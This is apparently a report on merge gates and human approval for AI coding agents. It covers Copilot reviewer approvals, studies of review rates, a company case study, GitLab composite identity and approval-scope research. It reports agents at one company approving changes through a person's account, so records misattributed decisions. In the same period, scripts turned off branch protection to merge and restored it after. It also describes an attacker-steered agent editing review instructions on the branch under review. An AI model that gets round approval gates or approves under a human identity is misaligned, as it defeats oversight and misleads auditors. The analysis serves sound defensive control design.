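On 1 September 2026, about two weeks after Farrag and Saber archived their documents, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that administrators can let Copilot code review submit approvals that count towards the required number. This product, which is separate from the cloud agent, had previously only commented on pull requests. The feature is in public preview and off by default. An enterprise can forbid it or leave the choice to its organisations, which can leave it to individual repositories. Repository administrators can limit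 it to certain file paths, for example by allowing it for documentation but not for payment code.

Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but that assessment doesn't count towards a merge. If a team turns on Copilot approvals, however, a Copilot approval satisfies the team's required-approval rule "the same way a teammate's approval would", according to GitHub's guide to the reviewer. If the rule requires only one approval, a developer could then write a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without involving anyone else, even if the team adopted the rule to get a second human opinion.

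It is unclear whether Copilot's reviewer can give an approval that counts on a pull request written by Copilot's own cloud agent. GitHub doesn't address the case in the announcement or the guide. It has separately said that the reviewer can now fully review the cloud agent's pull requests, where automatic requests previously produced only a limited review, but it didn't mention approvals there. The older rule that the cloud agent can't approve its own work doesn't answer the question either, because the reviewer is a different product with a different account name, and a check that only compared the two names would let the approval through.

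GitHub does not count an engineer's approval of a change they assigned to the cloud agent. But if the Copilot reviewer's approval counts, the engineer could assign the task, let the reviewer approve the result and then merge it without another person's approval. Teams that want a second person to approve such changes should leave Copilot approvals off for them, or require a human code owner's approval, until GitHub clarifies whether Copilot's approval counts or they have tested it in their own repository.

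The two products can also contribute to the same pull request. A user who agrees with one of the reviewer's comments can click a button to send it to the cloud agent, which then commits a fix to the branch. If the reviewer then approves the new version, some of the code it approves follows its own suggestion.

A more serious weakness is that an author, human or agent, can change Copilot's review instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing. Teams can tell Copilot what to look for by adding instruction files to the repository, and Copilot reads these files from the branch under review. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to try out new instructions before merging them. But an agent misled by an attacker could add an instruction to ignore a certain kind of file. Cursor avoids the equivalent problem by using the base branch for its approval policies. On GitHub, a sensible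 precaution would be to give the instruction files a human code owner.

Auditors may also find it hard to separate these approvals from human ones. GitHub's organisation audit log can mark an event as an agent's, but Farrag and Saber found that its entry for a submitted review does not record whether the review approved the change or only commented on it. The log also keeps such entries for only 180 days. The pull request names the approving account, so it is a better source.

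### How often someone else reviews an agent's change

These rules are optional, so their existence is weak evidence of how often a second party is involved in practice. Several groups have counted reviews in public repositories, but none measured exactly what a merge gate requires, and their results vary widely.

The agents in these studies almost never merged their own work under their own names. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the histories of 29,585 merged or rejected pull requests, most of them from mid-2025, from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that involve coding agents. The researchers used GitHub's account type and the account's name to classify each account as a human or an agent, and compared the account behind the first commit with the one that merged the pull request.

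Automated accounts merged 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of all those merged. An agent had made the first commit in only 14 of the 54, and even then the merging account was typically a general automation bot, not the coding agent. Thirty-three of the 54 had gone through a review phase first, and Chung and Hassan interpret these merges as human decisions that a bot then executed. The other 21 had no recorded review.

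Chung and Hassan report those 21 merges as 0.07% of all 29,585 pull requests and call this an upper bound on autonomous merging. As a share of the roughly 22,500 pull requests that were merged, the figure is about 0.09%. The true number could be much higher, because an agent that merges through a person's account looks like a human in this data. The bound applies at most to merges by accounts that are recognisably automated.

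In the same study, 90.3% of Copilot's pull requests went to review, as did 52.2% of Devin's and 51.3% of Cursor's, while 76.5% of those from OpenAI's tools and 37.6% of those from Claude Code went straight to an outcome. Chung and Hassan start the review phase as soon as anyone submits or requests a review, so these figures don't measure human review. Copilot requests a review when it finishes a task, and a review by another agent would also count. Among 34 repositories that used tools from both groups, part of the contrast reversed, so the repositories' own practices and rules probably explain some of it.

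*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined whether humans or agents had reviewed 33,596 agent-written pull requests in AIDev repositories with at least 100 stars (a GitHub measure of popularity). It found that 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from agents, and the remaining 15.9% had some visible human participation.

In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and humans, 69.9% of agents' pull requests had no visible human review, compared with 69.2% of humans'. These projects apparently record little human review whoever the author is, so the figures don't suggest that people review agents' code less than human code.

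On agents' pull requests, 25.9% of human review comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on pull requests by humans. A person who gives such instructions is helping to make the change, so if they then approve it, the approval is less independent than it appears from the record.

Duma and colleagues probably undercount human approval. They treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, but someone may have approved it without commenting, which is enough to satisfy a merge gate. Their sample also includes unmerged pull requests, so the 84% without human review is not the share of agents' code that entered a project unseen. Chung and Hassan used nearly the same set of pull requests, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

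Other counts suggest that a pull request's visible author affects how much scrutiny it gets. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests produced by a human and an AI together received no reviews or comments from anyone else. Pull requests by an AI alone attracted considerably more attention. Reviewers may trust a colleague's name even when an agent wrote much of the code. Alternatively, trusted contributors, who face less review anyway, may also use AI tools the most.

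*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a measure closer to non-author approval, the share of merged pull requests with a formal review by a human other than the author. It covers open-source repositories for AI research and development. The rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", which are accounts that submit unusually many pull requests. The paper identifies these accounts by volume alone, not by evidence of AI use, so some may simply be prolific people. In a fixed panel of active repositories, review rates declined less, to a quarterly median of 40%.

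Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a smaller and more recent count, gives a higher figure, with a human reviewer other than the author on 55.7% of 230 agent-written pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. The rates ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, but the six agents in the table average fewer than 40 pull requests each. Amplifying describes its figures as a proxy, not a census. The count covers only public repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least 10 stars, and it misses agents that work through a developer's account without attribution.

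A high merge rate with a low review rate doesn't mean that the agent merges its own work, though Amplifying also says it does. A person may read a change and merge it without submitting a review. This is the more likely explanation for many of these cases, because human accounts carried out nearly all the merges in Chung and Hassan's data, although an agent may have controlled some of those accounts.

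These counts don't show whether platform rules work, because the researchers don't know which repositories had them. Merging without review breaks no rule in a repository that requires no approvals. Chung and Hassan could not look up the rules afterwards, because GitHub discloses a repository's protection settings only to those with administrative read access. A better test would compare repositories with and without required approvals, but it would need their maintainers' cooperation.

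## Agents that approve through a person's account

Counts of agents in public repositories rely on account names, so they miss any agent that works through a person's login. Manji could identify such agents at Bashi AI because he had both the transcripts of his own agent sessions and the company's GitHub records.

### What GitHub checks when an approval arrives

Suppose Tom has logged in to GitHub on his laptop, and an agent session there runs a command that approves Priya's pull request. The command sends GitHub a token, a string of characters that gives access to Tom's account. GitHub looks up the token's account, confirms that this account didn't open the pull request, and counts the approval. It does this whether Tom read every line himself, told the agent to use its own judgement, or never heard of the pull request.

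According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, the platform mainly records the account, the verdict, the time, the commit and any text that came with the review. Reviewers have to write something when they request changes, but not when they approve. The record also gives the type of account, which would be "User" for Tom even if an agent sent the command. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look identical in this kind of data.

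A ban on self-approval guarantees only that different accounts open and approve a pull request. An agent with access to two engineers' logins could open a pull request with one and approve it with the other.

### How Manji traced approvals to agents

Bashi AI's engineering team consisted of Manji and two engineers, who reviewed pull requests and wrote code with their own agents. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's agent sessions used his account, which also had permission to manage branch protection, and the engineers' agent sessions used theirs.

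Manji's sessions had four roles. An orchestrator kept track of active work, wrote briefs, combined results and ran the merges. A project-management session reviewed pull requests, drafted messages for Manji and submitted approvals. Each "lane" session was responsible for one piece of work, such as a feature, and "workers" were subagents that another session started for a single step. Different agents wrote, approved and merged code, but they all did so through Manji's GitHub account.

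To estimate how much of the work involved agents, Manji looked for markers, such as a line in a commit that lists an agent as co-author. He found them on 229 of the 786 merged pull requests. Another 428 had no marker but came from his account, and he counted these as agent work because his sessions opened nearly all of his pull requests. Transcripts cover 342 of the 428 and show that a session opened 330 of those. Of the remaining 129 pull requests, a dependency bot opened 63, and 66 came from the engineers' accounts without a marker. The engineers marked their agents' work inconsistently, so some of those 66 probably involved agents too.

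Manji then searched the transcripts for commands that approved or merged a pull request, and matched each one to the GitHub event that followed. He allowed up to ten minutes between command and event for a direct command, and up to four hours for a script that waited for tests. When he checked random samples by hand, all 15 approval matches and 14 of the 15 merge matches were correct. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the matching covers only events from 14 September 2026 onwards. A match shows that a session sent the command, but not who decided to send it.

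### From an optional rule to an enforced one

The team tightened its approval rule in steps, and Manji divides the twelve weeks into three periods. For each merge, he used GitHub's records to see whether someone other than the author had approved the exact revision that merged, and whether that revision had already passed the required check. The results below exclude the dependency bot.

| Period | Rule in practice | Merges | Merges with both approval and a passing check |
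|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, 21 July to 27 September | Administrators could merge without approval | 391 | 103 (26.3%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | The rule applied, but administrators turned enforcement off for some merges | 59 | 41 (69.5%) |
| Enforced, 3 to 16 October | Enforcement stayed on | 273 | 267 (97.8%) |

In the setup period, 379 of the 391 merges had passed the check, but 264 had no earlier approval from anyone other than the author. In the enforced period, all 263 merges into main had both that approval and a passing check. The six exceptions all went into working branches that the rule didn't cover.

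The transcripts show that these figures are not reliable evidence that a second person approved every recent change to main, although an auditor who saw only the figures would probably conclude that one had.

### The 71 approvals that an agent submitted

Of the 263 merges into main in the enforced period, 71 (27%) rested only on an approval that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. The full breakdown is:

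| Account that opened the pull request | Source of the valid approval | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| Manji's | An engineer's account | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| An engineer's, with agent markers | Manji's account, through an agent session | 57 |
| An engineer's, without agent markers | Manji's account, through an agent session | 14 |

In the 57 cases with markers, one agent helped write the change and another submitted the approval, but GitHub's record showed a person approving a colleague's work.

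Over the transition and enforced periods, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests from the engineers, and an agent session submitted all 86 approvals. The project-management session would review the code, confirm that the tests had passed on the latest revision, and approve. Manji found 88 approval commands. Of these, 57 ran a script that approved only if every check on the latest revision had passed, and the other 31 called GitHub's command-line tool directly. The script prevented approval before the tests had passed but didn't check whether anyone had judged the code.

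Agents also carried out most merges. In the same two periods, 317 of the 332 merges went through Manji's account. He traced 262 to a session's command or one of the team's merge scripts, 24 to automatic merging that a session had switched on, and 24 to one-off scripts agents had written. He found no command for the other seven.

### What the 71 approvals do and don't show

Manji had decided on some of his account's 71 approvals himself and used a session to pass them on. He left others to sessions that he had told to look for reasons to reject the code. He kept no record of which were which, and says that nobody can now reconstruct it. The engineer who opened the pull request may also have read the change closely, but the records can't establish whether a second person did.

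Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so couldn't confirm that a second person judged the other 192 merges either. One engineer reported using review agents but checking their findings before posting a review. The true share of merges that no second person judged could therefore be higher or lower than 27%.

The 71 approvals were not necessarily self-approvals either. Manji directed the sessions that approved, while the engineers directed the agents that worked through their accounts. This would satisfy the authority matrix's condition that the author's and approver's accounts have no controller in common. The billing team in the earlier example allows this arrangement when Tom's reviewer approves work by Priya's implementer. Bashi AI could have adopted such a policy openly, but its records attribute the approvals to the technical lead, and Manji expects an auditor to read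 them that way.

By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. He proposes disclosing agent-submitted approvals in the system description (the company's own account of its controls) and keeping a record that a person with authority took responsibility for each decision. No auditor has assessed the company's evidence or this proposal.

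The study covers one company, one repository and three people, and its enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and used AI assistance to write the paper. He relied on platform records and saved transcripts, so the approval counts depend less on his memory, but the company can't release the transcripts for others to check. The result is strong evidence that a merge gate can work as configured and still not show whether a person made the decision.

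Manji also doesn't compare defects in the 71 changes with defects in the other 192. The study therefore can't show whether a person's approval would have kept any faulty or unsafe code out of main.

### Why a separate identity for each agent isn't enough

The obvious remedy is to give agents their own identities, so that an approval by the project-management session appears under its own name. GitHub offers identities for software, which it calls GitHub Apps. Manji cites another project that switched its agent to a GitHub App in October 2026 after finding the same problem.

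This makes the record more accurate, but it could weaken the approval requirement. On GitHub, the permission that lets an identity open a pull request also lets it submit reviews, including approvals. GitHub already lets a team count approvals from Copilot's reviewer, so an approval can meet the requirement even when the record shows that it came from an agent.

Bashi AI's shared account had the accidental benefit of preventing the project-management session from approving a lane session's pull request, because GitHub treated both sessions as the same user. An engineer's account had to approve the pull request, as happened 185 times in the enforced period. If Manji had given each agent its own account and changed nothing else, one agent could have approved another's work. He could also have approved it himself, because his account would no longer have been the author.

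Manji concludes that enforcement has to come from the rule that counts approvals. He recommends using separate identities, listing only people as code owners, and requiring an owner's approval. Agents could still open pull requests, comment and merge, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule. Only people could change the protection settings.

He had not tested this combination when he wrote the paper. Three days after the study's cutoff, agents at Bashi AI still used his account, but he planned to give them their own identity before the audit.

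### A code-owner list that contains only people

The list is a file named CODEOWNERS. Each line assigns one or more owners to a set of files. The pattern `*` matches every file, so a team could start with a single line that uses this pattern and names Priya and Tom.

According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the last line in the code owners list that matches a file takes precedence. If someone adds a later line for the documentation directory with no owner, anyone with write access, possibly including an agent, can approve changes there. GitHub also skips any line with invalid syntax and doesn't assign an owner who lacks write access. A small mistake could leave files without the protection the team thinks they have. The list also needs a human owner, or one agent could change it with another's approval.

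GitHub may keep some agents off the list anyway. In *Is it possible to add GitHub Apps Bot to CODEOWNERS?*, a thread on GitHub's community forum, 0gajun asked about this and GitHub replied that Apps can't be code owners. The thread is several years old, and the reply said that GitHub was considering the feature, so a team should check that the restriction still applies before relying on it. The restriction also wouldn't exclude an agent that has an ordinary user account. A team can name a group as an owner, so it has to check the group's members for such accounts.

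A people-only list ensures that an approval comes from a person's account, but that person may have requested the change. GitHub excludes the person who assigned the task only when its own Copilot agent did the work, so Priya could still approve her implementer's pull request as a code owner. The team would have to require Tom's approval through a separate convention or require two approvals from people. GitHub's code-owner rule can't enforce two approvals alone because it requires only one owner's approval.

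### Keeping approval credentials away from agents

A list of people gives no protection if agents can use those people's logins. Manji would have been a natural choice for code owner at Bashi AI. If his account had been on the list and his sessions had still been using it, all 71 approvals would have met the new rule.

The team therefore has to reserve at least one set of credentials for people. Agents that open pull requests or post review comments need their own identities. A narrower token for the same account isn't enough, because a token that can only read pull requests can't be used for this work either. The agents also must not be able to reach a login that a person has saved on the same computer. The team can, for example, run the agents on a separate machine and have people approve through a browser on their own computers.

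Manji applies the same reasoning to records of who decided. If a session writes "approved on Manji's instruction" in a review, that is only the agent's own assertion, and a confused or manipulated agent could write the same thing. A session identifier has the same weakness unless the platform ties it to an identity. Manji argues that a decision record is independent evidence only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use, such as an approval from an account that no agent holds.

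For Bashi AI, this would have meant Manji submitting about five more approvals a day himself, since the 71 merges took place over 14 days. Submitting them would take little time, but reading the changes could take much longer, and a busy person might accept the agent's recommendation without reading them. Separate credentials would show who took responsibility for that decision, which Bashi AI's records don't, but they might not improve the review.

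The rule requiring approval from someone other than the last pusher might also have rejected some of the 71 approvals, because Manji's account had made the last push by updating the branch from main. Manji has not tested whether GitHub would count such an update as a push that needs review.

### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab, another hosting platform, uses a "composite identity" to link an agent to the person who directed it (GitLab, 2025). A single token identifies both the agent's service account (a non-human account) and the person who made the request.

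GitLab allows a request only if both have access to whatever the agent is trying to use. If $G(h)$ is the set of things that person $h$ may do and $G(s)$ is the set that service account $s$ may do, then an agent with both identities may do

$$G(h,s) = G(h) \cap G(s)$$

In an example from GitLab's user guide *Composite identity*, a user with the Maintainer role starts an agent whose service account has the lower Developer role, and the agent works as a Developer. At Bashi AI, by contrast, each of Manji's sessions could do everything his account could, including switch off the gate.

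When an agent opens a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request), GitLab records the person who started the agent as the author. GitLab's developer guide *Composite Identity* explains that this preserves separation of duties, because GitLab by default doesn't let authors approve their own merge requests. For compliance, GitLab treats prompting an AI system to write code as equivalent to writing it yourself.

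GitLab's rule closes the gap left by a people-only list on GitHub. It also covers more kinds of agents than GitHub's rule for Copilot, because it applies to other vendors' agents and customer-built workflows, as long as they run through GitLab's agent platform.

An agent might also add commits to a merge request that someone else opened. For each commit, Git stores an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who recorded it. When an agent pushes a commit at a person's request, GitLab names the service account as author and the person as committer. If Tom asks an agent to fix Priya's merge request, he counts as a committer, and a project can bar committers from approving. That setting is off by default, so Tom could approve his own agent's fix unless the team turns it on.

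Since version 19.3, GitLab's audit log has recorded an agent's actions as taken by the service account "on behalf of" a named person. Such an entry would have distinguished what Manji's sessions did from what he did himself. It still wouldn't show whether he had made a particular decision, because a person who starts an agent doesn't necessarily decide everything it does afterwards.

Composite identity doesn't apply to scheduled automations, which have no person making a request. In these runs, the service account is both author and committer, and only its own role limits what the agent can do. The person who set up the schedule is neither author nor committer, so the rules described above don't stop that person from approving the result.

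GitLab also warns teams against using one service account for several features, because the same account could then appear to have both created and reviewed a merge request. A team can bypass composite identity by giving an agent a person's ordinary token. GitLab, like GitHub, would then have no basis for distinguishing the agent's approval from that person's. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) recommends combining composite identity with rules on who must approve a merge request, regardless of who opened it. The company reports no test of how well this combination prevents unsafe changes.

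## Push and merge rights that depend on conditions

Rules about what must be true when an agent pushes or merges are separate from rules about who may approve a change. A team might let an agent push to its own branch but not to main, or merge a pull request only while an approval and a passing test both apply to the latest commit. In the second case, any new commit takes away the agent's right to merge.

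### Conditions on branches, revisions and files

The simplest condition is which branch the agent pushes to. A platform can accept an agent's push to a work branch and reject the same push to main, whatever the code contains. Manji found that seven commits reached Bashi AI's main branch directly, all in the first two days, while the team was setting up the repository. Every later commit on main came from a merged pull request. Either branch protection or the team's habits could explain this.

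The right to merge depends on the state of the pull request, usually on whether the required check has passed on the head revision. Someone may push a new commit after an agent reads the test result but before it merges. To guard against this, Bashi AI's merge script named the verified commit in its merge request, so a late push would stop the merge.

A third condition depends on which files the agent changes. The billing team, for example, requires an agent to get a human's agreement before changing the test configuration. Changes to a check can be hard to trace afterwards. On 7 October Bashi AI split its required check from one job into several but kept the name "test", and GitHub's record of a pass doesn't show which jobs the check contained that day. Manji recommends keeping a separate history of the jobs in each check.

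### An algorithm for checking past merges

A merge can break these conditions even on a platform that enforces them, because somebody may have switched enforcement off or the merge may have gone into a branch that the rules don't cover. GitHub shows only the current protection settings, and Bashi AI's plan didn't include access to the audit log through GitHub's API. Manji therefore checked each merge against the records of reviews and test runs, which don't depend on the settings.

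Let $a$ be the account that opened the pull request, $h$ its head revision and $m$ the time of the merge. The algorithm first looks for a valid approval:

$$\text{approved} \iff \exists v:\ \mathrm{state}(v)=\text{APPROVED},\ \mathrm{user}(v)\ne a,\ \mathrm{time}(v)<m,\ \mathrm{commit}(v)=h$$

It then collects the set $R$ of all runs of the required check on $h$ that started before $m$. If $R$ is empty, the test condition fails. Otherwise the algorithm takes the run $r$ that started last and requires

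$$\text{checked} \iff \mathrm{result}(r)=\text{success} \ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{end}(r)<m$$

The merge satisfies the gate if both conditions hold. Using the last run matters when someone repeats a check. If a check passes at 10:00, restarts at 10:05 and is still running when the merge happens at 10:06, the condition fails because the last run was incomplete. Manji retrieved every attempt to handle such cases, because GitHub returns only the latest by default.

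Manji's written definition also requires the approval to be the reviewer's latest review before the merge. The printed algorithm leaves this out, so a team that copied it would count an approval even if the same reviewer later requested changes. The algorithm is stricter than GitHub about required checks, because GitHub also lets a pull request merge when one ends as "skipped" or "neutral". No required check at Bashi AI ended that way.

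The method needs about a thousand read-only requests to check all 786 pull requests, few enough to run on a schedule. It covers only approval and testing, not whether the branch was up to date with main, so two changes could each pass and still break the product when combined.

### One pull request that passed and one that failed

By 14 October, agent sessions at Bashi AI had built a redesign of the product's front end as a stack of eight pull requests. The bottom one, #1337, would merge into main, and each of the others into the branch of the one below it. An engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15 that day, with a written review for each.

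The algorithm gives opposite results for #1337 and for #1344, the second from the top:

| Evidence | #1337, merged into main | #1344, merged into a work branch |
|---|---|---|
| Time of merge | 18:06:44 | 17:16:56 |
| Approval of the head revision | 17:51:59 | None; the approval named an earlier commit |
| First check on the head revision | Ran from 18:06:05 to 18:06:30 and passed | Started at 17:27:29 |
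| Result | Both conditions hold | Both conditions fail |

An account other than the author's approved the head revision of #1337 about 15 minutes before the merge. The "test" check ended 14 seconds before the merge. It took only 25 seconds because "test" was by then a summary job that started once the real test jobs had finished.

For #1344, the algorithm finds an approval, but for a commit other than $h$. It then finds no run that started before the merge, so $R$ is empty. The check started ten minutes after the merge and passed, so its result can't have been a reason to allow the merge.

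### How the stack collapsed

#1344 lost its approval because of a merge nine seconds earlier. The orchestrator had planned to fold the upper seven pull requests into the bottom one and then merge the combined change into main after a final review. It issued one command that merged the seven in turn, from the top down, through Manji's account. The whole sequence took 58 seconds.

Each merge added a commit to the branch below, which gave the next pull request a new head revision. When the command reached that pull request, the engineer's approval was for the old head and no test had started on the new one. This happened six times. Only the top pull request, whose head hadn't changed, satisfied the gate.

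GitHub blocked none of these merges because Bashi AI protected only main and production. The team had deliberately left merges between work branches out of its policy, so the orchestrator broke no rule. When the combined change reached #1337, which led to main, GitHub dismissed the old approval. The engineer approved the new head 34 minutes after the last of the seven merges, and the required check passed.

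The collapsed stack is therefore weak evidence of danger, since all six late checks passed and nothing entered main without a current approval. But the final approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, and Manji points out that the records can't show whether the engineer examined the whole as closely as the separate parts. An auditor would also see that the technical lead made seven merges, six of them with outdated approvals.

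GitHub can apply rules to any branch whose name matches a pattern, so the team could have protected the work branches too. Each of the six lower pull requests in the stack would then have needed another approval and another test run before it could merge, even though the combined change would go through both again at the end. Testing only the combined change seems reasonable if the reviewer knows that this is the only required review. Manji recommends reporting results separately for each destination branch, because a single rate for the repository would mix merges into work branches with merges into main.

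### When the condition failed on protected branches

From 28 September to 16 October, 24 merges by people or coding agents at Bashi AI failed the test. Seven, including the six above, went into unprotected branches. The other 17 went into main or production between 28 September and 2 October, when agents had switched off part of the protection. On 29 September, a script set required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 30 September, under a recorded emergency change, scripts lifted the rules for administrators before each merge and restored them afterwards.

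Thirteen of those 17 merges received an approval later, and four never did. One of the thirteen was a release that went to customers about five hours before its approval. In all of these cases, the agents that held the right to merge could also remove the condition on it, so the condition did not actually restrict them.

The four merges that a script wrongly recorded as passing their tests happened in the same period. The script misread the results after somebody re-ran a failed job. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the failures may have been unrelated to the four changes, but the script had no way to detect that. Manji's team rewrote it to look up the required check on the exact head, as the algorithm does.

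Naming a revision also helps only if that revision is the one that merges. The project behind Bernstein's *Merge-gate stack* had six pull requests in progress at once, and each cancelled the others' test runs. The passing results it recorded were for revisions that never merged, and a burst of automatic merges then broke the main branch. The project had no merge queue, which orders waiting changes and tests the code that would result from merging them.

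### What happened to outdated approvals

The conditions worked on protected branches with enforcement on. In the same period, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests (25.3%) at Bashi AI because a later commit had changed the head. Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 again before the merge. The exception was the production release that went out early.

In 29 of the 106 dismissals, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with main. In 51, somebody had rewritten the branch's history, so the approved commit was no longer part of it. The remaining 26 followed new commits on top of the approved one. The 29 dismissals after updates from main took up reviewers' time for little obvious benefit, though such an update can still change how code behaves.

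One of the two engineers told Manji that approving an unchanged set of edits again took "close to zero effort". If reviewers are often asked to approve trivial updates, they may stop reading them. Requiring a new approval only when the edits themselves have changed would reduce the number of requests, but it would miss changes in the surrounding code.

A gate also does not enforce conditions that a reviewer states when approving a change. Just after the study's cutoff, the same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through Manji's account without the fix. A reviewer who wants GitHub to enforce a condition has to request changes instead.

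### Approvals that no longer cover what runs

A person who approves a pull request approves a specific commit, which fixes every file in the repository. Other approvals cover much less. A person may approve a deployment workflow, which is a file of commands, or let a coding agent run a certain command at any time. The workflow may contain a single command that sets up the servers described in another directory. If someone edits that directory after the approval, the deployment changes even though the workflow file does not.

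Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often this could happen. He calls the file that a person approves the entrypoint, and the set of repository files that a task is configured to read its authority set. If $A(R,t)$ is the authority set of task $t$ in repository state $R$, and an approval is tied to the contents of the files in a set $S$, then

$$\text{sound: } A(R,t)\subseteq S \qquad\qquad \text{exact: } A(R,t)=S$$

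An approval is sound if it lapses whenever anything in the authority set changes, and exact if it also stays valid after every unrelated change. If a tool loads all the files in a directory, a sound approval has to cover the list of files as well as their contents. Otherwise, someone could add a file and the approval would still be valid.

A program ties an approval to a set of files by computing a digest of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. It sorts the digests by file path and computes one digest of the whole list. Before the task runs, the program repeats the calculation and stops if the result differs.

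Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. He traced the references from each entrypoint by hand and counted the commits that changed a file in the authority set. There were 542, and 296 of them (54.6%) left the entrypoint unchanged. The counts imply the following trade-off for an approval that a team wants to keep in force:

| What the approval is tied to | Commits that end it | Relevant commits it misses |
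|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| The entrypoint | 246 | 296 |
| The authority set | 542 | 0 |
| The whole commit | Every commit | 0 |

Tying an approval to the authority set would mean a person has to approve again after about one commit in ten. Tying it to the whole commit is simpler and safer for a single run, and Hossen recommends this wherever possible, but it can't support a standing permission.

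The 54.6% figure comes from projects Hossen chose because their entrypoints rely on other files, so it doesn't describe repositories in general. One repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. When he resampled the repositories, the 95% interval ran from 35.6% to 70.6%. The commits were ordinary edits, so the figures measure opportunities for an unsafe change, not attacks.

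In local copies of two of the repositories, Hossen made two such edits outside the approved file. One gave a deployed role permission to write to storage, and the other lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both edits, but a check on the authority set rejected them.

The result also matters for rules about who may edit deployment files. Suppose the billing team's restricted list names the deployment workflow but not the files the workflow loads. In Hossen's repositories, a rule based on such a list would have applied to 246 of the 542 relevant commits. A team should build its list from what the deployment reads, which may include scripts and settings in distant directories.

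### Whether an agent can list the files

Working out the authority set is difficult even for a person. Hossen drafted 30 sets and then audited them, leaving only eight unchanged. In June 2026, he tested whether a coding agent could do the job after reading the repository, using OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent ran eight times on each of four tasks, three that relied on other files and one that needed a single file.

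He excluded two runs in which the agent had read a reference answer. In 59 of the other 62, the agent's record covered every audited file that was available to it. Only 24 records matched the audited set exactly, and most of the rest included too many files, which is safe but causes extra requests for approval. The number of exact matches rises to 40 if one task's reference set includes the whole directory that its tool loads.

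Two records were dangerous because they approved a deployment built on Terraform, a tool that creates cloud infrastructure from text files, but covered none of the 42 Terraform files. The digests were correct for the files the agent had chosen, so nothing in the records revealed the omission. Across 16 attempts at this task from identical starting files, the two products produced five different sets of files.

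These models are no longer the newest, and Codex ran with its reasoning turned off, so current agents may do better. The arrangement would still have a weakness, because the agent requesting approval for its own action would decide what the approval covers. Hossen recommends that the program enforcing the approval compute the digest itself, take the list from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs or a list that people have reviewed, and treat the agent's list as a proposal.

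Even a complete list covers only files in the repository. Secrets, outside packages and the state of the cloud servers can also change, and they need their own controls.

### Approvals that work once

At MewDesign, the company whose agent "loops" appeared earlier, an approval is a receipt for one action. It records who gave it, what action it allows, and the exact version and environment it applies to. Pang and colleagues define a receipt $r$ as valid in project state $G$ only if

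$$\mathrm{trusted}(r.\text{actor}) \wedge r.\text{target}=\mathrm{target}(G) \wedge r.\text{version}=\mathrm{head}(G) \wedge \mathrm{allowed}(r) \wedge \neg r.\text{consumed} \wedge \mathrm{fresh}(r,G)$$

A trusted person must have approved this action on this target at its current head revision, and the receipt must be unused and unexpired. The loop that runs test releases locks the pull request to that revision before requesting approval. A GitHub approval stays valid until the head changes, but this receipt can be used only once.

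Pang and colleagues describe one occasion when the rule stopped a change. A pull request had already passed through the test environment when review produced a new head revision at 14:59. This invalidated the lock, the approval and the test evidence, and a replacement pull request appeared two minutes later. At 15:56 the reviewing loop found that the replacement's test results still referred to an earlier state of the branches, and it stopped instead of accepting them.

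This is a single episode, and nobody tried to get an outdated approval through. The check also leaves a short gap between reading the head revision and acting on it, during which another commit could arrive. Naming the expected commit in the merge request itself, as Bashi AI does, would narrow that gap.

### Whether to guard the merge or the deployment

A merge gate keeps the main branch working, but each change may have to wait for its tests, which Anthropic found impractical. According to GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026), daily merges to Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At that rate, about 600 other changes would merge during a half-hour test run, and each could affect the result.

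In an October 2026 post, Anthropic said it had chosen to invest in tests that run after a change merges and before anyone deploys it, according to the French report *Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion*. A Japanese report on the same post, @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, adds that a merge queue that locks the whole repository doesn't work at Anthropic's scale, and that Claude quickly repairs the resulting conflicts.

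Review continued after the tests were moved. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that several agents review each pull request when it opens, and that entire codebases still require human approval. He also describes security scans in a staging environment, a copy of the product for testing. An agent that investigates production incidents can sometimes write a fix, but its account has no permission to deploy it.

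This arrangement can preserve separation of duties, because the author still can't accept the change alone. But the reviewer may now approve it before the full tests have run, so the deployment gate has to confirm that the tests passed on the version being deployed. Anthropic's account describes one company's practice with an exceptionally busy repository and doesn't compare how many faults each kind of gate catches.

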